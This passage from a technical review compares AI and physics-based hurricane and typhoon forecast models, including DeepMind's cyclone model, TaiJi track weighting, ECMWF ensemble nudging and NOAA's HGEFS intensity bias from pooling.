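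ECMWF's 9 km global model barely beat the baseline on intensity at three days and was worse at one day. DeepMind's model matched the official intensity forecast at three days. It was less dominant in the eastern Pacific, where its three-day track error was smaller than HCCA's (84 km against 106 km) but its wind error was larger (12.9 knots against 11.3). At four and five days, the regional model HAFS-A had the smallest wind errors.

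NHC's forecasters still did better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in maximum sustained wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Among storms from 2023 to 2025 that strengthened this fast, the forecasters detected more of the episodes and had a higher critical success index (CSI). One season is a small sample, since successive forecasts of the same storm share errors and the Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025.

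### DeepMind's model and the 2026 season

DeepMind's cyclone model forecasts intensity well even though its grid of about 28 km is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, probably because of its training data. Developers trained it on ERA5 and on IBTrACS, the international archive of best tracks, and then tuned it on ECMWF's starting states (National Hurricane Center, *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, 2026). The best tracks supply the true strength of storms that are too weak in ERA5. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* that coarse atmospheric data contains more information about intensity than researchers had recognised. They also found that adding the model to a weighted consensus substantially improved the consensus. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models'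 two-day forecasts.

By June 2026, NHC had added DeepMind's model to its simple consensus aids, as one of six members for track and one of eight for wind. A one-sixth weight is probably too low for track. In the 2025 comparison, three of the other five members had an average three-day error of about 190 km. If all five had errors of that size, weighting by the inverse of squared error would give DeepMind's model about 32%. But those figures come from one season, and the model's lead could shrink. NHC's June list of HCCA's members still had no learned model.

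Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores for the 2026 season up to 6 September in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's single learned model had the smallest track errors, up to 30% below NHC's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as NHC's. HCCA, a corrected blend, had the best intensity forecasts, and it included no learned model if its membership had not changed since June.

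*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab of forecasts for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida near Destin in October 2026. The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The learned ensembles of both centres did much better, and DeepMind's was best, predicting the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead.

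An average of the physics-based and learned tracks would have fallen between the two groups, making it more accurate than the physics-based forecasts but less accurate than the learned ones. Isaias is only one storm, though, and Hogsett notes that the physics-based models did better on some storms in 2025.

Forecasters want track forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than NHC's forecasts, but its early forecasts changed far more from run to run. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that keeps changing.

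### Storms that every model moves too slowly

Wang and colleagues built a version of TaiJi for cyclone tracks and compared it with an equal-weight consensus. On TaiJi's usual 1.5° grid, a cyclone's core covers only one or two cells, too few to locate its centre precisely on the combined map. They therefore extracted each member's track from its forecasts on a 0.25° grid. The network weights the five members' positions according to the initial state of the atmosphere, then adds a shift that it also predicts. Because a season provides only a few hundred cases to learn from, the same network also learned to combine six fields describing each storm's surroundings.

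For the storms of 2020, Wang and colleagues found that this system matched the consensus at 12 hours and beat it from 24 to 96 hours. Its error was about 10% lower at 36 hours, 8.3% lower at 48 hours and 6.7% lower at 96 hours, by which time the consensus was no better than its best member, FuXi. The advantage was largest when the members disagreed, reaching 17% at 36 hours in the third of cases with the widest disagreement. The initial state therefore seems to help the network choose among the models. This extra advantage faded after 60 hours.

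All five members move cyclones too slowly. At four days, they lag the real storm by an average of 73 to 120 km along its path. An ordinary weighted average can't remove a lag that every member has. TaiJi's weights don't have to add up to one, and its learned shift can push the storm ahead of all the members. TaiJi halved the consensus lag at ranges up to 60 hours, for example from 42 km to 21 km at 48 hours.

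The correction matters most at landfall. Between 60 and 84 hours before landfall, TaiJi's position error was 13–15% below that of the consensus. Its timing error was 20–24% lower at 60 to 72 hours, which matters because a storm that arrives earlier than forecast endangers people who are still preparing. The members being combined may err in opposite directions or all in the same direction. For Typhoon Hagupit, some members were early and others late, so the plain consensus was already within 14 km, and TaiJi cut the error to 7 km. For Typhoon Bavi, every member passed west of the true landfall point, and the consensus missed by 51 km and TaiJi by 37 km.

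*High-fidelity tropical cyclone prediction improves public risk communication and disaster mitigation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that learns weights for each storm's properties from the past errors of seven models. It then aligns the members of an ensemble with the combined storm and reconstructs consistent fields around it, which avoids averaging storms that sit in different places. For cyclones in the Northwest Pacific in 2023 and 2024, its 72-hour tracks were 15–25% more accurate than those of operational models. Operational models are easier to beat than a consensus, so this result doesn't show that the learned weights beat equal ones.

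### Steering the track without weakening the wind

Nudging suits cyclones because it changes the large-scale flow that steers a storm and lets the physics-based model simulate the core. Polichtchouk and colleagues compared the three ECMWF ensembles with best tracks for storms between October 2025 and May 2026.

| Ensemble | Gain in track forecasts over IFS-ENS | Average wind error after the first 12 hours |
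|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS (physics-based) | | 10–15 knots too weak |
| Nudged IFS-ENS | 12–24 hours, between days 3 and 6 | 10–15 knots too weak |
| AIFS-ENS (learned) | 12–36 hours, between days 1.5 and 6.5 | 23–30 knots too weak |

The nudged ensemble gains much of the learned model's advantage in forecasting cyclone tracks, though AIFS-ENS still had the smallest position errors. The nudged ensemble's winds are as strong as those of the ordinary IFS-ENS, but both are too weak. Polichtchouk and colleagues attribute this to the 9 km grid and expect a 4.4 km grid to reduce the error.

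In AIFS-ENS, the members' maximum winds differ from one another by much less than they differ from the observed wind, so the ensemble forecasts too weak a storm with too little uncertainty. In the other two ensembles, the spread in maximum wind is closer to the error. For track, the nudged ensemble has slightly too much spread, because nudging reduced its errors without reducing the differences between members.

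Pooling IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS in equal parts would give an average wind about 17 to 23 knots too weak, halfway between the two models' biases. Nudging therefore gives better intensity forecasts than pooling for these two models.

### Does pooling explain the weak point of HGEFS?

NOAA's HGEFS pools members from the physics-based GEFS and the learned AIGEFS. It improved on GEFS, with hurricane intensity the main exception. In its December 2025 announcement, reproduced by insideHPC, NOAA says that work continues on improving these intensity forecasts but gives no wind errors. It also says that AIGFS, a single learned forecast built from the same GraphCast model as AIGEFS, improves track forecasts but degrades intensity forecasts.

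Pooling can explain why HGEFS is worse than GEFS. HGEFS combines equal numbers of GEFS and AIGEFS members, so the bias of its average wind is halfway between theirs. If GEFS were 25 knots too weak and AIGEFS 35 knots too weak, HGEFS would be 30 knots too weak.

Any weakness in GEFS itself would come from something other than pooling, such as its 25 km grid, which is far coarser than the roughly 2 km grids that regional hurricane models use around a storm. AIGEFS has a 28 km grid, so grid size can explain little of any gap between the two halves. Training is the more likely cause. GraphCast smooths its forecasts, and NOAA trained it further on analyses that are also too coarse to contain a hurricane's full strength.

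NOAA could test whether pooling explains HGEFS's disadvantage against GEFS by measuring the average wind bias of GEFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS on the same storms. If the HGEFS bias is midway between the other two, pooling explains the whole disadvantage. If HGEFS storms are weaker than that, one possible reason is that the evaluators measured them on averaged maps, where combining members that place a storm in different positions weakens its winds. Hurricane winds taken from the ensemble mean in NOAA's public files are weakened in the same way.

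A centre can avoid the problem by choosing different members for track and for wind, as NHC does in its consensus aids, or by correcting the learned winds first. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, trained decision trees and a neural network on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the intensity error of AIFS Single. On the 2025 storms, the correction reduced its average wind bias from almost −29 knots to about −2 and cut its typical intensity error to about a third, or about 11 knots, as good as that of DeepMind's cyclone model.

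With a correction like this, pooling could strengthen the forecast winds. Averaging a learned forecast that is 2 knots too weak with a physics-based one that is 12 knots too weak gives a forecast that is 7 knots too weak, which is better than the physics-based model alone. ECMWF has so far trained the correction only on AIFS Single, although it has tried the prototype on AIFS-ENS for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026. Rapid intensification remains the hardest case. The correction reduced the error in these storms from about 70 knots to 23, but all the systems tested still underestimated the peaks of some of them.
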